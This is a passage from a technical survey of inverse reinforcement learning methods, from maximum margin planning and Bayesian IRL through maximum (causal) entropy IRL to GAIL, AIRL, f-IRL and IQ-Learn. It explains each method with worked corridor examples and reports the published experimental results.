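Matching feature expectations is demanding when the demonstrations come from several maps with different starting points and destinations. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted a mobile robot to plan routes over new terrain as its designer would, and they took no position on whether the designer was maximising a reward. They looked for the smallest weights that give each demonstrated path a higher reward than every other path, by a margin that grows with how far the other path departs from the demonstration. In the corridor, if each visit to Coffee counts as one unit of departure and there is no discounting, the reward for HOHO must exceed that for HOHC by at least 1 and that for HCHC by at least 2. The smallest weights that achieve this are 0.5 for the Office and −0.5 for Coffee. When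 no weights satisfy every margin, the method allows violations but penalises them.

To find the weights, the method adds a bonus for departing from the demonstration and uses the planner to find the best path. It compares that path's features with those of the demonstrated path, adjusts the weights to favour the demonstrated path, and repeats. If the demonstrated path scores well against alternatives that receive the bonus, it should compare even better once the bonus is removed.

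The method learned to follow roads in a new part of the map from one example path on a satellite image, and learned to stay under the trees from a different example. Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the next step directly, as in behaviour cloning. The classifier was typically right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its complete paths matched the demonstrations poorly.

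Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has an awkward side. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling for cases where someone knows which features are good and which are bad. They treated learning as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy ψ, possibly a mixture, and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert:

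v* = max over ψ of min over w of ( w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E )

Here the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so increasing a feature never lowers the reward. The apprentice could always copy the expert, so v* is at least 0. If v* is positive, the apprentice does better than the expert whatever the true weights are. The algorithm plays the game repeatedly, each time moving weight towards the features on which the apprentice compares worst with the expert. The number of rounds it needs grows with log k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k.

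Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with a deliberately bad expert, who drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. The older algorithm reproduced those figures exactly. Their algorithm drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road, but it did the same with no expert at all, so the result came from the prior knowledge that speed is good and crashes are bad. With a fast expert who hit 1.1 cars a second, it drove just as fast and hit 0.5 cars a second. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but this forces v* to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

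A year later, *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaced the repeated rounds with one linear program. Its variables are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The constraints make these numbers consistent with the transition probabilities, and the program maximises the apprentice's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature. On a gridworld of 48 by 48 cells with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95 per cent of the expert's, compared with 1,128 seconds for the fastest version of the game-playing algorithm. It also returns a single policy, whereas the original game-playing algorithm returns a mixture. With imperfect experts, it did less well than the game-playing algorithm. When the true weights were random and the expert cared only about staying on the road,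 the expert's policy was worth 7.49 on average, the linear program's 8.12 and the game-playing algorithm's 9.74.

The 2008 program returns a policy without a reward. That suits someone who wants the task done in the same environment, but it gives up the main attraction of IRL, a reward that the learner can reuse in other environments.

### Keeping every reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer, so the learner should return a probability for every reward. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which rewards are plausible before any demonstration. It then needs the probability that an expert with reward R takes action a in state s, which they took to be proportional to

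exp( α Q(s, a) )

where Q is the ordinary action value, without an entropy bonus, and α expresses confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert acts at random, and as α grows the expert almost always takes the best action. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by these probabilities, one for each observed action, and the result, after rescaling, is the posterior distribution.

Suppose the learner in the corridor considers three rewards equally likely: 1 for the Office only, 1 for Coffee only, or 0 everywhere. With α = 2, the agent turns right in the Hall 86 per cent of the time under the first reward, 14 per cent under the second and 50 per cent under the third. HOHO contains two right turns. After one such walk, the probabilities of the three rewards are 73, 2 and 25 per cent, and after ten walks the first is practically certain. Repetition helps because an indifferent agent would sometimes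 have turned left. But it can't distinguish the first reward from a fourth candidate, 0 for the Office and −1 for Coffee. The gap between the two rooms is the same under both rewards, so the agent's expected behaviour is the same too, and the odds between them stay at their prior value.

The prior therefore makes explicit what earlier methods assumed implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior if the user has no view about the reward, a Laplace prior (sharply peaked at zero) if most states probably have little or no reward, and a prior with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals. They proved that when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, the 2000 linear program returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim showed that most other early algorithms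 also amount to finding the most probable reward in a model of this kind.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly except in very small problems, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts at a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the current policy is no longer optimal under the new reward, the algorithm repairs it with a few steps of planning. It always accepts a change that makes the reward more probable. It accepts a change that makes the reward less probable with a chance equal to the new reward's probability divided by the old one's. In the long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

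A learner that needs only a policy can reduce the posterior over rewards to its average. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so the optimal policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. The average is also safer than the most probable reward when the posterior has several separate peaks. The spread of the posterior shows which parts of the reward remain uncertain, and so where another demonstration would help. The Bayesian method also tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations and can combine evidence from several experts.

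Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect expert. One had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered the rewards more accurately than the algorithm from 2000 and led to better policies. The comparison somewhat favored PolicyWalk, because the older method assumes a perfect expert. In simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states did better than priors that treated each state separately.

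### Repeated planning and hand-made features

*Guided Cost Learning* (2016) identifies two obstacles to using methods like these on real robots. Many of the methods have to find an optimal policy each time they revise the reward, and most depend on carefully designed features.

Abbeel and Ng's loop solves a complete planning problem in every round. Maximum margin planning solves one for each training map at each step, and PolicyWalk has to check its policy after every proposed change. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) needs much less computation for each sampling step and scales better than PolicyWalk. The linear program of 2008 avoids the loop, but it needs a variable for every state-action pair, or 262,144 for a 256-by-256 grid with four moves. Arora and Doshi list this disproportionate growth in computation among the central difficulties of IRL, and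 long tasks make it worse.

A designer could avoid choosing features by giving every state its own, which would allow any reward on states but require more data. On the 128-by-128 grid, the number of features would rise from 64 to 16,384, and the number of demonstrations required by Abbeel and Ng's formula would rise from about 100,000 to about 44 million. In later applications, designers chose a small number of features by hand. Ge describes a four-legged robot that learned to cross rough ground with a reward built from 25 features. Its teachers found it hard to demonstrate a full sequence of footsteps, so they taught the body's path and the foot placement separately.

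## How does maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning work?

Many different policies can match an expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer one matching mixture of policies to another. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the problem with a taxi driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model that matches the driver's feature expectations must produce the same totals, on average, over the same trips. It could spread the miles over many trips, as the driver did, or it could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one and drive in circles on that trip until it had made up the totals.

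In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues considered all the probability distributions over whole trajectories that match the expert's features, and chose the one with the highest entropy. This follows the principle, put forward by the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957, that a model should assume nothing beyond what the evidence requires.

### The least committed distribution

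Suppose an observer of the corridor's simple task sees HOHO three times and HCHO once. Without discounting, which keeps the numbers simple, the agent visits the Office 1.75 times per walk on average, and Coffee 0.25 times. Here are three distributions that match those averages:

| Distribution | HOHO | HCHO | HOHC | HCHC | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations themselves | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
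| Only the two extreme walks | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.09 |

The entropy of a distribution P over trajectories τ is −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). It is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. To find the last row, write φ(τ) for the feature totals along a trajectory and φ̃ for their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy under two constraints: Σ P(τ) φ(τ) must equal φ̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here a vector w for the features and a number c for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

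−log P(τ) − 1 + w · φ(τ) + c = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp( w · φ(τ) ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(τ)) over all trajectories. The reward enters almost as a by-product. Nothing in the problem mentioned one, but w · φ(τ) is exactly the total reward of a trajectory when w holds the reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

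If the rewards for Coffee and the Hall are fixed at 0 and the Office has reward r, the four walks in the corridor have weights e^(2r), e^r, e^r and 1, and the expected number of Office visits is 2e^r / (1 + e^r). This equals 1.75 when e^r = 7, so the fitted reward is ln 7, or about 1.95. The weights are then 49, 7, 7 and 1, and dividing them by their sum, 64, gives the probabilities in the last row of the table. The agent never walked HOHC, but it is as probable as HCHO because the two walks visit each room the same number of times.

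As before, only the gap between the two rooms matters, so 2.95 for the Office and 1 for Coffee would fit just as well. The gap depends on both how much the agent wants the Office and how consistently it acts, and the model can't separate the two. Had the agent walked HOHO all four times, no finite reward would fit, because the expected number of visits approaches 2 only as r goes to infinity. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* avoids this problem by penalizing large weights.

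### Fitting the weights

With more than one feature there is seldom a neat solution like ln 7, so the learner has to search. Maximising entropy under the feature constraints turns out to give the same weights as maximising the probability of the demonstrations under the formula for P(τ). The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w · φ̃ − log Z(w)

and its gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, is

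∇L(w) = φ̃ − Σ P(τ) φ(τ)

The gradient is the demonstrated feature count minus the expected count under the model. The learner raises a feature's weight when its expected count is too low and lowers it when the count is too high. In the corridor, all four walks are equally likely at r = 0, so the expected number of Office visits is 1 and the gradient is 0.75. At r = 1, the expected number is 1.46 and the gradient is 0.29. At r = 2, it is 1.76, which is slightly too high, so the learner moves back towards r = 1.95. When transitions are deterministic, L has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. At the peak, the expected and demonstrated feature counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies.

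The sum over trajectories is hard to compute because there are so many of them. A corridor walk of 40 moves has about a million. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute the expected visits in two passes, without listing any trajectories.

The backward pass finds the total weight of all the ways to continue from each cell. For the corridor with the fitted reward, counting each reward on arrival, it goes like this:

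1. With no moves left, every cell has weight 1.
2. With one move left, the Hall has weight 7 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 8, from the Office and Coffee. The two end rooms lead only to the Hall, which pays nothing, so they have weight 1.
3. With two moves left, each end room has the Hall's weight from the previous step, 8.
4. With three moves left, the Hall has weight 7 × 8 + 1 × 8 = 64, which is Z.

Dividing each action's contribution by the total gives the policy. At the start, the agent turns right with probability 56/64, or 7/8, and on the last move the probability is again 7/8.

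The forward pass then applies this policy move by move. The agent starts in the Hall, is in the Office after one move with probability 7/8, is back in the Hall after two, and is in the Office after three with probability 7/8. The Office probabilities add up to 1.75 expected visits, as they should. Each pass sweeps over the cells once per move, so computation grows only linearly with the length of the walk.

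### Whole routes or single actions

Bayesian IRL also gives better actions higher probability, but it does so one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At A the driver chooses between two streets, one leading straight to B and the other forking later. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at A, so the direct route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. These shares change on the way back from B to A, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third in both directions.

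They consider this an advantage of their model, because in the action-by-action model the best route may not be the most probable one. But the maximum entropy model's predictions depend on how routes are counted. If the map showed the direct street as two separate carriageways, the model would predict that half the drivers take it instead of a third, even though the street itself hadn't changed.

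### When the environment is random

So far, an action has had only one possible outcome. For random transitions, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions:

P(τ) ≈ exp( w · φ(τ) ) × Π T(s′ | s, a) / Z(w)

where Π multiplies the transition probabilities along the trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Where it has a large effect, the formula goes badly wrong.

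Suppose an agent in the Hall has a single move. Turning left leads to Coffee, which has a reward of 0. Turning right leads to the Office (reward 5) with probability 0.1 and down a flight of stairs (reward −5) with probability 0.9. The expected reward for turning right is −4, so a sensible agent turns left. But the formula gives turning right a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵, or about 14.8, and turning left a weight of 1, so the model predicts that the agent turns right 94 per cent of the time. It also implies that an agent who turns right nearly always reaches the Office, because the trajectory down the stairs has almost no weight.

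Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, identified the fault. In effect, the older model lets the agent choose the outcome of its action, with a penalty equal to the negative log of that outcome's probability. Here the penalty is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3, so an Office worth 5 still looks worthwhile. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example, in which an agent can take a safe two-step path or a shortcut that may lead somewhere bad.

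The remedy is to measure only the randomness that belongs to the agent. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's chance. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes, through what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Causal entropy keeps only the part from the choices:

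H = E( −Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) )

"Causal" means that each action may depend on what has already happened but not on what comes later (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026). For example, an agent deciding whether to turn right can't take into account the stairs it will discover only later.

### The soft Bellman equations

The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy that still matches the expert's features. Gleave and Toyer again attach multipliers to the constraints, and the multipliers for the features again become reward weights. Setting the derivative with respect to each action probability to zero shows that log π(a | s) must equal the reward for the action, plus all the reward and entropy the agent can expect afterwards, minus a constant for the state. Call the first two terms together Q(s, a) and the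 constant V(s). Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the constant is fixed, and the result is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ over a of exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

The last line is the policy of the partly random expert that Cao and colleagues studied, with λ = 1. The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations, which differ from the ordinary Bellman equation only in replacing the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This "soft maximum" is close to the true maximum when one action is much better than the rest. If two actions are both worth 0, it gives 0.69, which is the entropy of choosing between them with equal probability.

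The main change in the soft Bellman equations is that they average V over the possible next states. The older model averages exp(V) instead, so one very good outcome can dominate. Under the soft Bellman equations, turning right in the stairs example has Q = −4 and turning left has Q = 0, so the agent turns right less than 2 per cent of the time.

When transitions are deterministic, there are no alternative next states to average over, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two models are identical. In the three-move corridor, V at the start is ln 64, the logarithm of the number from the backward pass.

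As before, the learner solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forward to count features, and adjusts the weights by the difference between the feature counts in the demonstrations and those from the policy. With random transitions, this procedure matches maximum likelihood exactly only if there are enough demonstrations for the observed outcomes to reflect the true probabilities.

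The 2010 paper also proved a guarantee for prediction. Suppose a forecaster knows only the environment and the expert's feature expectations, and must predict the expert's actions one by one. The penalty for each prediction is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the action the expert took. The maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case penalty over all experts consistent with what the forecaster knows. The older model lacks this guarantee when transitions are random.

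In one simulation, three agents chased and avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, where attempted moves could fail up to 80 per cent of the time. After training on five 40-step trajectories in each of six settings, the causal model predicted the agents' next moves consistently better than the older model. In another test, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey made five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of a hovering helicopter. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from them because none of the reward functions it could choose from made such flying optimal. The causal method's controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

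Rawat and Rust find that maximum entropy IRL is nearly identical to economists' own model under economists' usual assumptions. They contrast it with Bayesian IRL, which treats a random choice as an error, whereas the entropy bonus in maximum entropy IRL makes choosing randomly optimal.

### A second look at the 2008 model

Not everyone abandoned the older formula. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it has an exact justification after all. Let q(τ) be the product of the transition probabilities along a trajectory, including the probability of the starting state. Among all distributions that match the expert's features, the 2008 formula gives the one closest to q, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

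Σ P(τ) log( P(τ) / q(τ) )

This derivation doesn't assume that randomness has little effect. It doesn't fix the problem in the stairs example, however, because a distribution can be as close as possible to the real probabilities and still distort them.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithm doesn't compute the model's gradient exactly when transitions are random, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their proof uses an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. There, the published algorithm computes the same expected number of visits to every state whatever the reward is, while the model's formula gives higher probability to trajectories through high-reward states. But no agent could make those states more likely in such an environment, so the example is evidence against the formula at least as much as against the algorithm.

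Still, their exact algorithm learned better rewards in practice. They tested it on a standard problem, a slippery frozen lake of 16 cells, with 50 demonstrations. They measured error as the value lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one, summed over the states. The error was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a version revised in 2010. The comparison didn't include causal entropy, so it doesn't show which model is better for this problem.

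### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The method's first large test was on roads, where the result of each turn is predictable and the two models agree. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS to record 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and over 900,000 actions. Each destination was a state in which costs stopped. The reward had 22 features, which described road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too roundabout, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

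Given the start and end of a trip, each method had to predict the route:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest estimated route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

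Maximum entropy performed best, and the differences were statistically significant, but it beat the action-by-action model by only about one percentage point in distance. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences at all. To speed up computation, the researchers trained the model on a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment, and trained on 80 per cent of the trips. The shared distance rose to 82.6 per cent, and 61 per cent of trips matched. Since the features and the amount of training data both changed, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

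Maximum entropy outperformed methods that count what drivers did at each junction, much like behaviour cloning. It predicted 93.2 per cent of 55,725 turns correctly, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best counting method. Giving a counting model a more precise destination made it less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 85.8 per cent with no destination to 59.3 per cent with a very fine grid of destinations, because few past trips matched any given case. A learned reward applies even to streets that nobody in the data has driven, so information about the destination improves predictions.

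The reward model could also predict a driver's destination by combining the probability of the route so far with how common each destination was. After a tenth of the trip, its predictions were off by 6.7 km on average, compared with 7.7 km for an existing system that assumed drivers move efficiently towards their goal. Around the middle of the trip, the existing system was about as good or slightly better.

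Success on roads did not carry over easily to other data. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues modelled the daily activities of 12,248 people from an American survey. Their method needed 118.3 bits to encode a person's day, compared with 122.6 for a simple model that predicts each activity from the one before. Snoswell and colleagues tried the 2008 algorithm on taxi trips in Porto, where it predicted routes far worse than assuming that drivers took the shortest one. Their exact version did better than that assumption. The 2008 algorithm may have done badly partly because the Porto test did not use a limited set of reasonable routes, as the Pittsburgh test did.

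All these tests measure prediction only, since nobody knows the drivers' true reward.

### A neural network as the reward

A weighted sum of features can't express some quite simple preferences. For example, someone might like a place with exactly four trees nearby and dislike one with five. In Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a neural network takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. The rest of the method needs little change, because the gradient splits into two factors:

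∂L/∂θ = Σ over s of ( demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s ) × ∂R(s)/∂θ

where θ now stands for the weights inside the network. The two passes supply the first factor. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for training neural networks, supplies the second. In the corridor with all rewards at 0, the Office gets an error signal of 1.75 − 1 = 0.75, Coffee gets −0.75 and the Hall gets 0. The network changes its weights to raise the first reward and lower the second. A network with a single linear layer gives back the original method.

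Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on small simulated maps, with demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. On one map, the reward depended on the distances to objects of two colours, and the linear model failed to capture it. The best existing method, which used Gaussian processes (a flexible statistical way to fit curves), did better than the network when there were few demonstrations, but the network did about as well once it had enough.

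On a harder map, every cell was red or blue at random. A cell had a positive reward if exactly four of the nine cells in and around it were blue, a negative reward if exactly five were, and no reward otherwise. The network clearly outperformed the Gaussian processes, which assume that cells with similar surroundings have similar rewards. That assumption fails on this map because one extra blue cell can turn a positive reward into a negative one. In a further test, the network received only the raw map and learned by itself to use neighbouring cells. It needed more demonstrations but approached the performance it had with ready-made features.

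Gleave and Toyer point out that when the reward is nonlinear, the original justification of maximum entropy subject to matching features no longer applies, although the maximum likelihood justification still does and the method seems to work well. The likelihood may also have several peaks. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on this general form of the gradient. A neural network can remove the need for hand-made features, but Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm still has to solve the whole MDP again after every reward update.

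## How is the reward learned when states are too many to enumerate?

Maximum entropy IRL goes through every state once per move. This is manageable for a corridor, or even for Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments. But a robot arm's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so its states can't be listed, and nobody can write down the transition probabilities for almonds sliding out of a cup. Since about 2016, most methods have used samples instead. They run a policy, record the states it visits and correct the reward accordingly.

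### Guided cost learning

The main obstacle is Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all trajectories. *Guided Cost Learning* estimates it from M trajectories drawn from some distribution q:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp( R(τ) ) / q(τ)

where R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the fact that q produces some trajectories more often than others. This technique is called importance sampling.

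In the corridor, the fitted reward gave the four walks weights of 49, 7, 7 and 1, so Z is 64. If q is uniform, a sample contributes 196, 28, 28 or 4. These average 64, but each is far from 64. If q is proportional to the weights, every sample contributes exactly 64. The choice of q matters much more for longer walks. With 40 moves, about three-quarters of Z comes from walks that reach the Office at least 17 times out of a possible 20, and a uniform sampler produces such a walk about once in 776 tries.

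The ideal q is the maximum entropy distribution itself, which the learner doesn't have yet. The algorithm approaches it gradually:

1. Run the current controller on the robot a few times and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Use the pool to estimate Z, and adjust the reward, which is a neural network, so that the demonstrations become more probable.
3. Improve the controller a little under the new reward, and go back to step 1.

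The learner updates the policy only slightly after each change to the reward, so it does not have to solve a full planning problem. As the policy improves, its samples become more useful. The learner also needs no transition probabilities in advance, because it observes what each action does when the robot moves.

A neural network can easily overfit a few dozen demonstrations, so the researchers added two penalties. The first penalizes rewards that fluctuate sharply along a trajectory, and the second penalizes rewards that do not rise steadily during a demonstration. The second suits tasks that consist of progress towards a single end state.

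They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. In one task it had to slot a plate into a dish rack, and in the other it had to pour almonds into a cup. (Their own hand-written reward for the first task made the robot so aggressive that it cracked a plate.) These are the success rates:

| Task | Earlier method, which doesn't adapt q | Policy learned along with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
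|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column shows the test of the reward. The plate reward worked for new rack positions, but the pouring reward often failed when the cup moved. The researchers concluded that on hard tasks the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

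### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why someone who only wants the policy should learn a reward at all. Their answer uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s)

For HOHO with γ = 0.9, the occupancy measure is 1.81 for turning right in the Hall, 0.9 for returning from the Office and 0 for everything else. Syed, Bowling and Schapire used the same quantities as the variables in their 2008 linear program and proved that each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy.

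Suppose a learner runs maximum causal entropy IRL and may choose any cost function c, where a cost is a negative reward, subject to a convex penalty ψ(c). It then runs reinforcement learning on the result. Ho and Ermon proved that these two steps together produce the policy that minimises

ψ*( ρ_π − ρ_E ) − H(π)

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and H is causal entropy. ψ* is the largest gap in total cost that any cost function can open up between learner and expert, after subtracting its penalty. IRL followed by reinforcement learning is therefore a roundabout way of matching the expert's occupancy measure, and the choice of penalty decides what counts as a close match.

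With no penalty, the two occupancy measures must be equal, and the costs are the multipliers on that constraint, as the reward weights were on the feature constraints in maximum entropy IRL. But exact matching works poorly with few demonstrations, because the learner may never do anything the expert wasn't seen to do. At the other extreme, a penalty that allows only costs that are weighted sums of a few features gives Abbeel and Ng's method, apart from the entropy term. That method scales well, but it can't imitate an expert whose true cost lies outside the allowed set.

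Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a penalty in between, for which ψ* can be estimated by training a classifier. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier that separates its images from real ones. GAIL repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its state-action pairs.
2. Train the classifier, called a discriminator, to output D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the expert.
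3. Take a reinforcement learning step with −log(1 − D) as the reward, so that the policy moves towards pairs that look like the expert's.

Suppose the expert in the corridor turns right seven times in eight and the learner only half the time. The best discriminator gives a right turn a 64 per cent chance of being the expert's and a left turn 20 per cent, so the rewards are 1.01 and 0.22. The learner therefore starts turning right more often. Once it does so seven times in eight, its turns can't be distinguished from the expert's, so D is 50 per cent for both turns and both rewards are 0.69. As the imitation improves, the reward approaches a constant, and any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward. An agent trained from scratch on the final discriminator would have no reason to prefer the Office.

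On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the hardest, a running humanoid, it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never passed 60 per cent. Cloning did better on one task, in which a simple arm reaches for a target. GAIL used few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true reward. Ho and Ermon tested only the policy, not any recovered reward.

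### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the game but changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive it. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) )

where π is the learner's current policy, which is known, so training the discriminator adjusts only f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. In other words, the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus.

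When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half everywhere. But exp f now equals π, so f = log π(a | s), which is not constant. Cao and colleagues' formula gives this same reward when v = 0. It favours turning right whichever room is there.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb whatever depends on where an action leads. After training, one keeps g and discards h. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant.

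The guarantee that g transfers to any other dynamics also requires that chains of linked states connect all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. As before, the corridor doesn't meet this condition unless the agent can also wait in the Hall. AIRL could still learn how much more reward the Office gives than Coffee, which is enough for transfer if the rooms change places.

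Fu and colleagues tested the rewards by training new policies on them in changed environments. In random MDPs with 16 states, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than chance. In a small maze where a wall moved after training, state-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently.

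The hardest test was the ant with two disabled legs, mentioned earlier. AIRL's reward produced the crawling gait, which scored 130.3 on average over five runs. GAIL, the imitation method that failed, scored −58.8. AIRL's reward captured the direction of travel but led to less than half the score of an agent trained on the true reward, which was 315.5.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a simulated running "half-cheetah", with no change of environment, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,839.8, slightly more than the expert, while state-only AIRL scored 891.9.

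### Matching where the expert goes

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) dropped actions from the comparison between learner and expert. Their method adjusts a state-only reward until the learner spends its time in the same states as the expert. They derived an exact gradient for this adjustment, based on how often the expert visits each state relative to the learner.

The corridor demonstrations average 1.75 Office visits per walk. While the learner's reward is still 0 everywhere, the ratio of expert to learner visits, excluding the start, is 1.75 for the Office, 0.25 for Coffee and 1 for the Hall. Summing the ratios along each walk gives 4.5 for HOHO, 3 for HCHO and HOHC, and 1.5 for HCHC. Walks with higher totals contain more Office visits, so the gradient raises the Office's reward and lowers Coffee's. This method needs no actions, and a designer can even specify the desired distribution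 of states by hand.

To test the rewards, Ni and colleagues trained new agents on them from scratch in the original environments. With one demonstration, the new agents earned between 82 and 102 per cent of the expert's return on four simulated bodies. Maximum entropy IRL with a state-only neural network did about as well, at 79 to 96 per cent. They also repeated the disabled-ant test:

| Source of the reward | Score on the disabled ant |
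|---|---|
| AIRL | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 141.1 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, state-only network | 145.5 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The three learned rewards score about the same, which suggests that restricting the reward to states matters more for transfer than how it is fitted. AIRL was also hard to reproduce. Ni and colleagues' version, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, produced policies that earned at most 19 per cent of the expert's return on the four bodies, even after extensive tuning.

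State matching can fail on tasks where order matters. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out that two different policies can have identical state distributions. Without discounting, the paths HCHO and HOHC both visit the Hall twice and C and O once each, but only HCHO delivers a coffee.

### One function instead of two

Adversarial training is unstable because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided this by learning only Q, the soft action value. The soft Bellman equations already turn any Q into a policy, and rearranging the first of them gives a reward as well:

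r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V is again the soft maximum of Q over the actions.

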